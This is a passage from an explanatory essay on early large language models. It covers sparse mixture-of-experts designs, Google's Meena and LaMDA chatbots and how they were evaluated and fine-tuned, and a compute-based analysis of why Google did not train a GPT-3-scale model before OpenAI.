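GPT-3 used more than a hundred times as many parameters on each token as GShard or Switch Transformer, and took several times as much total compute to train.

The number of parameters used per token understates the model's ability, though, because the idle experts do improve predictions. The T5 results allow a rough estimate of how much. From 0.7 to 11 billion parameters, T5's loss fell by about 0.065 with each doubling. Switch-C's loss was 0.052 lower than the largest T5's, so a dense model of roughly 20 billion parameters should match it. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since the largest T5 trained on slightly easier text. By this estimate, the 1.6-trillion-parameter Switch-C was well ahead of any dense model Google had published, but far short of GPT-3.

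The design itself was sound. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes that year's leading Google models as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers, and cites the 2017 layer, GShard and Switch Transformer. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's own GPT-OSS among the models that use it. But newer models are much less sparse. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model that sends each token to 8 of 256 experts and uses 9.8 billion of its 229.9 billion parameters. Both shares are around 5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for Switch Transformer.

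Engineers have also found better ways to balance the load across experts. MiniMax-M2 adds an adjustable number to each expert's score and relies much less on an auxiliary loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a method that needs only a slight auxiliary loss, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

### What were the models for?

The 2017 paper is the best evidence here that Google researchers wanted enormous language models for their own reasons. Its trillion-parameter goal came 17 months before GPT-1. But Shazeer and colleagues set that goal in parameters and words, not compute. If such a model had used as little compute per word as their largest one, training it on a trillion words would have taken about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, a five-thousandth of what GPT-3 used. Like the 2016 models, theirs were trained only on isolated sentences.

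GShard shows that, before GPT-3 became public, Google was willing to give an entire TPU pod to one very large model, but that model could only translate into English. Lepikhin and colleagues chose translation because it was a demanding test of their software and because Google wanted a single model that could translate between all languages. They noted that quality was still improving with size, but urged others to pay as much attention to the cost of training.

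Switch Transformer was closer to a general language model, since it trained on ordinary web text. But it was trained to fill gaps in that text, as T5 had been, and was fine-tuned before producing any of its results on language tasks. Patterson and colleagues date its training run to October 2020, five months after GPT-3 appeared. Fedus and colleagues still did not test few-shot prompting. Google introduced GLaM, its sparse model for prompting, in December 2021.

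## What did Meena and LaMDA show about making a chatbot larger?

Google's largest training run before GPT-3 became public produced Meena, a chatbot that a Google Brain team introduced on 28 January 2020. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as the largest T5, but the team trained it for 30 days on a full TPU v3 pod with 2,048 cores. The team trained it only to predict the next token.

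Most chatbots at the time were specialized and did badly when users strayed from the expected topics. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, wanted a chatbot that could talk about almost any subject. They suggested people might use it to practice a foreign language or talk with characters in films and video games.

### Seven turns of conversation

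Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues made Meena's training data from public social media threads (*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, 2020). A message in a thread can have several replies, and each reply can have its own replies, so any path through the thread reads as a conversation. Each message on a path became a response for the model to predict, with up to seven earlier messages as context. The team removed messages with links, messages from usernames containing "bot" and messages that a classifier flagged as offensive. That left 867 million examples with 40 billion words, about eight times as much text as GPT-2 trained on.

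Meena's encoder reads the context and its decoder writes the response, each handling at most 128 tokens. The model had one encoder block and 13 decoder blocks, because the team found that a stronger decoder mattered most for good conversation. The blocks followed the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the transformer that Google researchers had found with a program that tries many designs and keeps altering the best ones. The variant helped a little, giving Meena a perplexity of 10.2, compared with 10.7 for the largest ordinary transformer the team trained for the same number of steps.

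With nearly all its layers in the decoder, Meena was closer to GPT-2 than to T5.

### Picking one reply out of twenty

A trained model outputs only probabilities for the next token, so the software needs a rule for turning them into a reply. Beam search, a common method, keeps several partial replies and repeatedly extends the most probable ones. When the team used it to answer "Why do you like the ocean?", the top ten replies were nearly all versions of "I don't like the ocean, I love it" or "Why don't you like the ocean?"

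Meena used a simpler method, which the team called sample-and-rank. The software writes 20 replies independently, choosing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and then sends the reply that the model rates most probable. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how adventurous the random choices are. The softmax divides every token's score by T first:

probability of token i = e^(score of i / T) / sum of e^(score / T) over all tokens

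In an example with three invented scores, a lower temperature moves probability toward the favorite.

| Next token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.88 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| ocean | 1 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| snorkeling | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Meena's standard sampling temperature was 0.88. With sampling, the replies to the ocean question mentioned snorkeling, marine biology and a childhood in the desert. Sampling also produces nonsense, so Meena ranked several sampled replies and sent the best one. Ranking 20 replies raised its conversation score by about 10 points compared with sending the first one. Ranking 400 made the replies less sensible.

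### Sensible and specific

That score was the Sensibleness and Specificity Average, or SSA, which the team devised for Meena. Human raters first decide whether each of the chatbot's replies makes sense in context, and mark it down if it is illogical, off topic or factually wrong. They then decide whether the sensible replies are specific to the conversation, and count the rest as not specific. "That's nice" is a sensible response to "I love tennis", but it would suit dozens of other remarks. A reply that mentions Roger Federer is specific.

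SSA is the average of the two percentages:

SSA = (% sensible + % specific) / 2

To show why the score needs both sensibleness and specificity, Adiwardana and colleagues built a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70 percent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 percent for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. But none of the simple bot's replies were specific, so its SSA was (70 + 0)/2 = 35 percent. DialoGPT's replies were specific 39 percent of the time, so its SSA was 51 percent.

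That comparison used a fixed set of 1,477 short conversations. In the main test, people chatted freely with each bot for 14 to 28 turns, starting with "Hi!"

| Speaker | SSA in free conversation |
|---|---|
| People | 86% |
| Meena, full version | 79% |
| Meena, base version | 72% |
| Mitsuku | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 56% |
| DialoGPT | 48% |
| XiaoIce | 31% |

Mitsuku had won the Loebner Prize, a contest for humanlike chatbots, five times, but the version on its website was different from the one that had competed. XiaoIce's score probably understates its quality, because its makers had designed it to keep users coming back and the testers shared one account, which confused its record of who it was talking to.

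People made sense 97 percent of the time but were specific only 75 percent of the time, so a chatbot could in principle beat their 86 percent average by being more specific than people usually are.

The base and full versions of Meena used the same trained model. The team gained 2 points by changing the sampling settings and 5 more by adding a hand-written rule against repetition. Together, these changes closed half of the gap between the base version and people. About a third of the base version's conversations had become repetitive toward the end. In one, Meena wrote five times that it would love to go to Japan, even after the user had accused it of lying.

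### "Make it bigger"

An end-to-end chatbot is a single network that learns conversation from examples, with no hand-built parts. In considering where to go next, Adiwardana and colleagues asked, "could we simply take an end-to-end model and make it bigger", or would it need other components? They believed Meena had answered the question in favor of making it bigger.

Their main evidence came from eight versions of the model. Versions with lower perplexity tended to have higher SSA, and a straight line through the eight points accounts for 93 percent of the variation in SSA (R² = 0.93). If the line continued, further reductions in perplexity would bring a chatbot up to the human score. Adiwardana and Luong planned to keep lowering perplexity with better algorithms, designs and data, and more compute.

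Google's result was a stronger argument for scale than it may seem, because it supplied something missing from OpenAI's scaling laws, which came out the same month. The scaling laws connected a model's size to its loss. Google's result connected perplexity, which falls along with loss, to something people notice in conversation. Together, the two results make a reasonable case for a much larger chatbot.

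Google's experiment on its own didn't measure the effect of size, though, because the eight versions differed in training time, design and training method as well as in their number of layers and attention heads. A small model could also move along the same line by training for longer. Google researchers later cited Meena as evidence of a strong correlation between model size and conversation quality, which was more than the experiment had tested.

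Adiwardana and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether the trend would hold at lower perplexities. It can't continue all the way to a perplexity of 1, because people are unpredictable. "How was your weekend?" has thousands of good answers, and even a perfect model couldn't predict with certainty which one a particular person will give.

### One dataset, over and over

Meena's training text was also too small for a much larger model. By the team's count, training went through the whole dataset 164 times, but the 738,000 training steps given in the paper would allow for at most about 50 passes. Either number is high, and the model began to overfit its training text. The team dealt with this using dropout, which randomly switched off a tenth of the values in some layers during training.

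More recent work gives an idea of how little the later passes were worth. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared models trained on repeated text with models trained on fresh text. A second pass was almost as good as new data. But after roughly four to ten passes, depending on how much training each parameter received, the repeated tokens were worth on average only half as much as fresh ones. Their formula for this point is

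passes ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens / parameters)^0.24

For Meena, which trained on 10 trillion tokens counting repeats, the formula gives about 20 passes. This extrapolates far beyond the evidence, because Chai and Xiong tested no more than 16 passes and mostly used models with under 400 million parameters. Still, they found that with a fixed amount of text, larger models tolerate fewer passes. A Meena ten times as large would have needed a lot more text, and the team had prepared only 40 billion words of filtered conversation.

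### What the conversations were about

Google measured SSA on a narrow kind of conversation. In *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, Doğruöz and Skantze (2022) had two people classify 50 of Meena's published conversations. Both labeled 44 of them as small talk, which people make to pass the time and avoid being rude. Hardly any involved persuading someone, giving instructions or making a decision.

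The conversations Google had collected between pairs of people were even more uniform, with 49 out of 50 labeled small talk. So the uniformity came from the instruction to chat about anything, rather than from a weakness in Meena. The human score of 86 percent therefore measures how people do at small talk with strangers.

Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledged that their fixed test contained no factual questions, such as how fast a cheetah runs, and no arithmetic, even as simple as 1 + 1. They tested nothing outside conversation. Few-shot prompting would have been difficult anyway, because Meena's encoder could take in only 128 tokens, or about 85 words, a sixteenth of GPT-3's limit. In a 28-turn conversation, Meena lost the first half well before the end.

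Meena showed hints of wider ability. In one conversation it wrote that a cow had gone to Harvard to study "Bovine sciences" and that horses go to "Hayvard". The team searched the training data for the joke and couldn't find it.

### A smaller chatbot that people preferred

Three months after Meena appeared, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) at Facebook tested the idea that perplexity was what mattered. For *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model, with a design much like Meena's, on Reddit discussions. They then fine-tuned it on small collections of conversations that showed personality, knowledge and empathy, and forced its replies to be at least 20 tokens long.

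Google had not released Meena, so Roller and colleagues used its published conversations. Raters read a conversation with Meena next to one with a Facebook model and chose the speaker they would rather talk to at length.

| Facebook model | Fine-tuned on conversation skills? | Preferred to Meena |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | Yes | 75% |
| 9.4 billion | Yes | 67% |
| 0.09 billion | Yes | 61% |
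| 2.7 billion | No | 53% |
| 2.7 billion, no minimum length | Yes | 50% |

A model with about a thirtieth of Meena's parameters beat Meena. Without fine-tuning, or without a minimum response length, a model of Meena's size only matched it. Facebook's largest model had a lower perplexity than its mid-sized one (12.2 against 13.3 before fine-tuning), but raters slightly preferred the mid-sized one when they compared the two directly. Roller and colleagues couldn't explain this.

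The experiment doesn't refute Meena's result, because wanting to talk to someone is different from finding their replies sensible. Facebook's replies were also twice as long as Meena's, and raters may have liked that. When raters chose which speaker sounded more human, Facebook's share of the choices fell from 75 percent to 65. Roller and colleagues thought their chatbot was much worse than its scores suggested, and blamed short conversations that stayed on shallow topics. But two models with the same perplexity could evidently get very different ratings, so a team that only worked on lowering perplexity would miss some easy improvements.

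### LaMDA: half conversation, half everything else

Google announced Meena's successor, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), at its developer conference on 18 May 2021. In the demonstrations, LaMDA spoke as Pluto and as a paper airplane, according to Tech Brew's *Google I/O included a conversation with Pluto* (2021). Google explained in its written announcement, *LaMDA*, that the model differed from most language models because it had trained on dialogue. Readers could easily have taken LaMDA for a bigger Meena.

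However, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), the technical description published that January, reports that only half of the training data was dialogue.

| Source | Share of training data |
|---|---|
| Conversations from public forums | 50% |
| C4, the web text made for T5 | 12.5% |
| Programming websites | 12.5% |
| English Wikipedia | 12.5% |
| Other English web pages | 6.25% |
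| Web pages in other languages | 6.25% |

They chose this mixture mainly to make the model good at conversation, but also to preserve other abilities, such as writing code. The collection held 1.56 trillion words, nearly 40 times as many as Meena's. Training ran for 3 million steps of 256,000 tokens each, which covered only about 0.8 trillion of the 2.8 trillion tokens available. This avoided the repeated passes over the same data that had limited Meena.

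The largest LaMDA model had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. It was an ordinary dense, decoder-only transformer with 64 layers. Google trained it for 58 days on 1,024 TPU v3 chips, a full pod, using slightly more compute than GPT-3. Before fine-tuning, the model used Meena's sample-and-rank method with 16 candidate replies.

### Fine-tuning for quality and safety

Thoppilan and colleagues added a third measure to SSA. They thought a chatbot could be sensible and specific but still dull, as when it explains that you throw a ball by picking it up and then throwing it. Raters therefore also judged whether a reply was interesting, meaning witty, insightful or likely to arouse curiosity.

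To improve quality, Google's researchers collected 6,400 conversations with LaMDA and had five people rate each reply. They turned each rating into training text containing the conversation, the reply, the name of a quality such as "sensible", and a 1 or a 0. The model learned to predict the final digit, so it could rate its own candidate replies before sending one. The researchers did the same for safety with 8,000 conversations, including some in which people tried to provoke harmful replies.

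When LaMDA answers, it writes several candidates and drops any that it rates as too likely to be unsafe. It ranks the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the probability that the model gives to a favorable rating. Suppose that someone mentions having started guitar lessons. With invented probabilities, "That's nice" might get 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05, for a total of 3.00. A reply about a mother's vintage guitar might get 0.90, 0.80 and 0.30, for a total of 3.80, and LaMDA would send that one. Meena ranked replies only by how probable they were, which tends to favor stock phrases like "That's nice".

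Thoppilan and colleagues also used these ratings to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue, then trained the model further on them.

### Looking things up

A language model can state false things fluently, and some facts change after its training ends. LaMDA therefore learned to use a search system, a calculator and a translator. People had conversations with the model that called for facts, checked its claims with the same tools and rewrote its replies to match what they found. Google then trained the model on records of this work.

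LaMDA drafts a reply, then writes either a query for the tools or a final message for the user. The first word shows which it is. If it writes a query, it receives a short result and repeats the process. In one example, the draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31, the search returns 35, and the final reply gives the correct age.

In a longer example, a user brought up the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. The draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, whose career was over before her first solo exhibitions. Two searches returned nothing to support this. LaMDA replaced the claim with one it had found, that Gascoigne practiced Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture, and added a link.

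### Size against fine-tuning

Thoppilan and colleagues trained models of three sizes and tested each with and without fine-tuning. In the table, "grounded" is the share of replies with factual claims in which a reliable source supported those claims. "Informative" is the share of all replies that contained supported facts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded | Informative |
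|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, no fine-tuning | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 | 29.2 |
| 8 billion, no fine-tuning | 79.1 | 46.5 | 11.3 | 87.5 | 47.1 | 29.5 |
| 137 billion, no fine-tuning | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| 137 billion, quality and safety only | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 | 67.9 | 50.5 |
| 2 billion, all fine-tuning | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 | 53.0 | 41.8 |
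| 8 billion, all fine-tuning | 88.0 | 77.4 | 22.2 | 93.5 | 64.6 | 50.2 |
| 137 billion, all fine-tuning | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 | 62.3 |

Making the model almost 70 times as large raised its scores for sensibleness, specificity, interestingness and safety by 3 to 5 points each. Both factual measures rose by about 12 points, which fits T5's results on quiz questions. Size accounts for only part of these gains, because the largest model also trained for about six times as many steps as the two smaller models.

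Fine-tuning improved LaMDA more than added size did on every measure except groundedness. On the other five, the 2-billion-parameter model with all the fine-tuning beat the untuned 137-billion-parameter model. Thoppilan and colleagues estimated that a dense model without fine-tuning might have to be several orders of magnitude larger than LaMDA to give responses as sensible as those of the fine-tuned LaMDA.

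But size helped more once the models were fine-tuned. In fine-tuned models, going from 2 to 137 billion parameters added 20 points to groundedness and 10 to sensibleness. Without fine-tuning, the same increase in size added 4 points to sensibleness. In the largest LaMDA model, fine-tuning for quality and safety alone raised groundedness by 10 points, and learning to use the search system added another 5.

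These results count against the simplest reading of Meena, that size is enough to make a chatbot's conversation more human. On Meena's fixed set of short conversations, the untuned LaMDA averaged 65 percent for sensibleness and specificity, while the base version of Meena had scored about 72 percent with a fiftieth of the parameters. The two teams counted ratings differently, so this doesn't prove that LaMDA was worse. Thoppilan and colleagues also didn't report LaMDA's perplexity on Meena's data, so we can't properly check whether the relationship Meena found between perplexity and human ratings held for the larger model. But if size were enough, a chatbot 50 times as large should have been visibly closer to human conversation, and it wasn't. After fine-tuning, LaMDA averaged 86 percent.

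The fine-tuned LaMDA even gave more interesting replies than people did. Thoppilan and colleagues warned that this was a weak standard, since the pay gave the crowdworkers who wrote the human replies little reason to be interesting. LaMDA was still much less factually accurate than people who could use a search engine. It could also make odd mistakes, such as describing "giant robots from the planet Cybertron" when a user asked how transformers work.

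### Which of the two was Google's GPT?

Meena had the same training task as GPT and most of its architecture, but it was trained only on conversation. Its developers wanted a chatbot, and they hoped to improve it by lowering its perplexity. Their plans did not call for a model that could also translate, summarize or answer exam questions.

Like GPT-3, LaMDA was a dense decoder trained on general text, and it was of similar scale. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that before fine-tuning it could serve as "a general language model". They also prompted it to play Mount Everest by starting the conversation with a single greeting from the mountain. Even without fine-tuning, the model stayed in character in 85 percent of its replies, but only 18 percent were helpful, compared with 65 percent after fine-tuning.

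Other Google researchers were using such models for general work before the LaMDA paper came out. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) describes decoders of up to 137 billion parameters, trained on web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia, that wrote short programs after seeing examples in the prompt. A month later, Wei, Bosma and colleagues published *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), in which they tested LaMDA's base model with GPT-3's prompts. They then fine-tuned it on 62 datasets of language tasks written as instructions, always leaving out the type of task they were about to test. The fine-tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tests when neither model had examples in its prompt.

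FLAN also showed a benefit of size that had not appeared in the chatbot tests. Training on instructions made models of 68 and 137 billion parameters much better at new kinds of task, but made models of 8 billion or fewer worse. Wei and colleagues suggested that the training tasks used up the small models' capacity, leaving none for learning to follow instructions in general. Judging the same models only by their small talk would have given much less reason to build the large ones.

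LaMDA, unlike Meena, had the form of a GPT, and its base model was the first that Google researchers used as one. Whether it was intended as one is less clear. In *LaMDA*, Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) mentioned that language models in general could translate, summarize and answer questions, but they presented LaMDA as an advance in conversation. Half of its training data fits that purpose, while the other half made the model useful to colleagues who wanted a GPT and who, by 2021, could compare it with GPT-3.

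## Could Google have trained a GPT-3 first, and why did it not?

Google had enough computing power to train GPT-3 before OpenAI did. In December 2019, it was training a single language model, Meena, on 1,024 TPU v3 chips. At the speed they were running, those chips could have done all the computation needed to train GPT-3 in about 84 days.

It's harder to tell why Google didn't use its chips to train a model like GPT-3. Its researchers may have doubted that a much larger model would be worth the money. The company may have divided the chips among so many people that nobody could get enough. Or the people with the chips may have wanted to build something else.

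### What each run used

Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, measured how fast Google's chips ran on four large models. OpenAI gave them the corresponding figure for GPT-3. The LaMDA row uses the numbers in Thoppilan and colleagues' paper.

| Model | When it trained | Chips | Days | Trillion operations per second, per chip | Total compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-3's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
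| T5 | September 2019 | 512 TPU v3 | 20 | 45.6 | 4.05 × 10^22 | 13% |
| Meena | December 2019 | 1,024 TPU v3 | 30 | 42.3 | 1.12 × 10^23 | 36% |
| GShard | April 2020 | 1,024 TPU v3 | 3.1 | 48.0 | 1.33 × 10^22 | 4% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10,000 V100 GPUs (assumed) | 14.8 (assumed) | 24.6 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 100% |
| Switch Transformer | October 2020 | 1,024 TPU v3 | 27 | 34.4 | 8.22 × 10^22 | 26% |
| LaMDA | By September 2021 | 1,024 TPU v3 | 57.7 | 69.5 | 3.55 × 10^23 | 113% |

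The total is the number of chips times their speed times the length of the run. For Meena that is

1,024 × (42.3 × 10^12) × (30 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.12 × 10^23 FLOP.

The chip count and training time given for GPT-3 are estimates. OpenAI had published the total training compute, and Patterson and colleagues assumed 10,000 GPUs because an NVIDIA press release had suggested that number. They note that 20 weeks on 1,000 GPUs would fit the total equally well.

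To find how long Meena's chips would have needed, divide GPT-3's total by what they did in a day:

(3.14 × 10^23) / (1,024 × 42.3 × 10^12 × 86,400) ≈ 84 days.

A run that began on New Year's Day 2020 would have finished in late March, two months before OpenAI published its paper.

The 84-day estimate is probably too optimistic. Google's totals count every operation the chips performed, including any they repeated to save memory, while OpenAI calculated GPT-3's total from the model's size and the amount of training text. Recalculating intermediate results adds about a third to the work, which would stretch the run to 112 days, though it would still have ended in April.

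Teams also need trial runs before the final training run. Patterson and colleagues mention a Google project on automated model design in which exploration took about as much compute as the final training. If a GPT-3 project had needed the same share of compute for exploration, a single pod would have been busy for most of the first half of 2020, and Google would have needed a second pod to be confident of finishing first.

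### Would the model have fit?

GPT-3 has 67 times as many parameters as Meena, so Google would have had to split it into more pieces, and the chips might have run more slowly.

Google had enough memory to train a model the size of GPT-3. At 16 bytes per parameter, 175 billion parameters need 2.8 terabytes during training, and a TPU v3 pod had about 33 terabytes. Communication between chips is a more serious concern, but T5, with four times Meena's parameters, ran slightly faster per chip than Meena.

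LaMDA largely shows that Google could have trained a GPT-3 without waiting for a new machine. It has 137 billion parameters and took more total compute than GPT-3, yet Google trained it on the same number and type of chips as Meena. Each chip ran 64 percent faster than in the Meena run, so better software evidently helped.

Google also had enough text. C4, the web collection made for T5, is 750 gigabytes, or about 150 to 190 billion tokens if a token averages four or five characters. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so Google would have gone through C4 about twice, and that much repetition does little harm.

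### Money and electricity

The essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million. Google could easily have afforded that, although it was a lot for a machine-learning experiment.

Training a GPT-3 would also have taken only a tiny share of Google's electricity. Training Meena used 232 megawatt-hours, so a run 2.8 times as long would have used about 650, or 0.005 percent of what Google consumed in 2019.

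Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already paid for a computation of similar scale in 2017. By OpenAI's estimate, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used about half as much compute as GPT-3. This comparison slightly overstates how close Alphabet had come to a GPT-3-scale training run, because much of that compute went to playing games, which separate machines can do without constantly exchanging results.

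By 2021 Google was even giving this much computing power away. Patterson and colleagues mention free access for outside researchers to about 500 petaFLOPs of TPU compute, roughly the peak speed of four v3 pods. If those chips could have been linked and run as efficiently as Meena's, they would have trained a GPT-3 in about three weeks.

### A GPT on Meena's budget

Google could have come close to GPT-3 without spending anything beyond what it spent on Meena. By the rule that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, Meena's compute would have covered a decoder with

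(1.12 × 10^23) / (6 × 300 × 10^9) ≈ 62 billion parameters

trained on as many tokens as GPT-3. That would have been nearly four times the size of Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model, the largest dense language model anyone had announced before GPT-3.

How good would it have been? *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses a formula from the GPT-3 paper for the loss a model reaches with a given amount of compute:

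loss ≈ 2.57 × compute^(−0.048)

Compute here is measured in petaFLOP/s-days, each being the work done in a day at 10^15 operations per second. GPT-3 used 3,640, which gives a loss of 1.73. Meena used about 1,300, which gives 1.82. So a general text model trained with Meena's compute should have come within about 5 percent of GPT-3's loss.

This is an estimate from a fitted curve, and few-shot ability improves with size in ways that the loss doesn't capture. But it suggests that Google could have trained something recognizably like GPT-3 without tripling its largest run, by using the same compute on general text instead of social media conversations, and on one large model instead of many passes through a small one.

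### The case for scale in early 2020

In December 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained models for translation, next-word prediction, image recognition and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data. In all four areas the error fell along a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Better model designs lowered the line but didn't seem to make it steeper.

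That second finding should have interested a lab that was inventing better designs. If it holds, a new design improves results once, while adding data keeps improving them at a predictable rate. But Hestness and colleagues mostly studied the amount of data, and their language models were recurrent networks, so they didn't show how a transformer would perform with a hundred times the compute.

OpenAI's scaling laws filled much of that gap in January 2020, and a manager could use them to work out what a given budget would buy.

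But Kaplan and colleagues published these results only about four months before the GPT-3 paper. In that time, Google would have had to read them, agree to act on them, prepare the software and complete a run of at least 84 days. So to release a GPT-3 first, Google would almost certainly have had to commit to it before the best public argument for it existed. OpenAI had the results earlier because its own researchers had produced them.

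Google had its own reasons to expect larger neural networks to perform better. In Patel's 2025 interview, Jeff Dean recalled an experiment from the early days of Google Brain, which he co-founded. The team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos, and one of its artificial neurons came to respond to cats. The network was probably 50 times larger than any before it, and it improved on the best result on a large image-recognition test by a relative 60 percent. Dean said he had concluded that scaling up neural networks was a good idea and "we should keep pushing on that".

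By the time of GShard, some Google researchers considered it settled that scaling improved models. Lepikhin and colleagues called scaling "a sure-fire approach for better model quality" and presented cost and difficult programming as the remaining obstacles. They had trained the model they were describing before GPT-3 became public.

Nobody had forecast few-shot prompting. *The Scaling Hypothesis* asks whether anyone predicted, with numbers, that these abilities would appear where they did, and answers "Not that I know of". A reader could predict from the curves that a larger model would have a lower loss. But the predicted loss fell by only 5 percent between 1,300 and 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days, and a reasonable person might not have paid much for that improvement.

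### Did Google doubt that scale would work?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people to match GPT-3, but lacked "the courage of their convictions". He thought Brain was too practical and too focused on the short term to spend heavily on a speculative idea, and that it would build something like GShard mainly for its expected use in Google Translate.

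He thought DeepMind had a different reason. It expected to build intelligence from well-designed components, one for each ability, and would scale up a component only once it worked. OpenAI lacked the staff and secure funding to compete with DeepMind on those terms, so it lost little by betting on an idea its rivals disliked.

Gwern was an outsider, and his evidence was thin. He pointed to the disdain for scaling among machine-learning researchers on Twitter, but they weren't the people managing research at Google. He also noted that by 26 October 2020, five months after GPT-3, nobody else had published a dense model larger than Microsoft's. But a model of that size takes months to plan, train and write up, and Google had made its answer, LaMDA, public by May 2021. Gwern had also doubted that GPT-3 would change many organizations' research philosophies, and he was wrong about Google's.

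His guess about GShard was good. Patterson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Google's large translation models already handled billions of queries a year for each less widely supported language.

Meena doesn't fit his description nearly as well. Brain was evidently willing to fund speculative work, since the Meena team had a whole pod for a month with no product to put the chatbot in. The team came away thinking that a bigger model could reach human quality, which is a version of the scaling hypothesis restricted to conversation.

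Raffel and colleagues, who developed T5, were more interested in models that needed less compute than in larger ones, but there is no sign that they expected the gains from size to stop soon.

International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Noam Shazeer wrote a memo predicting that Meena could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. The Journal's sources were people familiar with the memo.

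The memo is evidence that someone at Google foresaw the importance of scale independently only if Shazeer wrote it before GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. He isn't credited on the January 2020 Meena paper but is credited on the later LaMDA paper, so a later date is possible. If he wrote the memo in the second half of 2020, GPT-3 could have influenced it heavily.

Even an early memo would only show what Shazeer believed, which is already well documented. He and his colleagues were aiming for a trillion-parameter language model in January 2017. He was also highly regarded at Google. In 2015 Eric Schmidt, the company's former chief executive, told an audience at Stanford that if anyone could build AI with human-level intelligence, it would be Shazeer. But as far as anyone has reported, Shazeer had no executive who would turn his idea into a training run on general text.

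### What the people involved say now

Google co-founder Sergey Brin (2025) made the most direct admission: "We for sure messed up." In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a conversation at Stanford that December, he said Google underinvested after publishing the transformer paper, didn't take the work seriously enough, and "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute". He also said the company had been too scared to put chatbots in front of people. He credited OpenAI with seeing what to do, but pointed out that some of its people, such as Ilya Sutskever, had come from Google.

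Founders rarely say this about their own companies, so Brin's statement deserves some weight. But he was judging decisions from 2017 onward by what everyone knew in 2025. Nearly every technology company in the world would look foolish by that standard for not having spent enough on language models. Brin was also somewhat removed from the decisions. He and Larry Page gave up their executive posts at Alphabet in December 2019, the month Meena was training.

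His account is also kinder to Google than it first sounds. In the same answer, Brin said the company had the neural-network research, the data centers and its own chips, and had long been a big investor in computing. By this account, Google had everything it needed and only failed to use it, which is easier to say once the company has caught up.

Both halves of his answer are consistent with the compute table. Google had spent heavily on machines but had not used much of that capacity for any one language model.

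Later in the conversation, Brin said that better algorithms had contributed more to AI progress over the past decade than larger computers. He called frontier-scale computing the dessert after the main course of algorithmic work. One of Google's founders still held this view in 2025, so it's not surprising that its researchers spent so much effort on model designs in 2019.

In Dean and Shazeer's account, unlike Brin's, some people at Google believed in language models all along. When Patel interviewed them, Shazeer called next-word prediction "AI complete", meaning that a system that did it extremely well could do pretty much anything, which was also OpenAI's bet.

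Both men had reasons to remember it this way. They were leading Google's AI work at the time of the interview, and people who backed an idea that succeeded rarely recall doubting it. Shazeer's loyalties have also shifted. He left Google in 2021, complaining that it was too cautious, and founded a chatbot company. After Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back, he told Fast Company that Google had "developed and owns much of the technology behind the LLM revolution". In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026).

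But papers from years before GPT-3 document Dean's large network and Shazeer's giant language models, so we don't have to rely on anyone's memory to know that both men favored scale. It is much less certain that either of them, in 2019, expected a plain text predictor to become useful for nearly everything. Shazeer, at least, had not foreseen how well pre-training would transfer between tasks.

Google's researchers thought bigger models would be better and said so in print, so a general disbelief in scaling is a poor explanation for why Google didn't train a GPT-3 first. If they doubted anything, it was the narrower claim that GPT-2's clumsy answers to prompts would become good ones with a hundred times the parameters, and OpenAI was only guessing about that too.

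### Who could get hold of a pod?

David Luan ran engineering at OpenAI before moving to Google to work on large language models. In a 2024 interview on the podcast Latent Space, he blamed Google's failure to build GPT-3 on the way Brain shared out its chips. Researchers received credits for computing time, so anyone who wanted a giant training run had to persuade some 20 colleagues to put their own work aside. OpenAI's managers, by contrast, could decide to use most of the company's computers for one project.

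This explanation works even if many people at Brain believed in scale, because a researcher with a good argument for training a GPT-3 would still have had to get the chips from colleagues who had good reasons to use them for something else.

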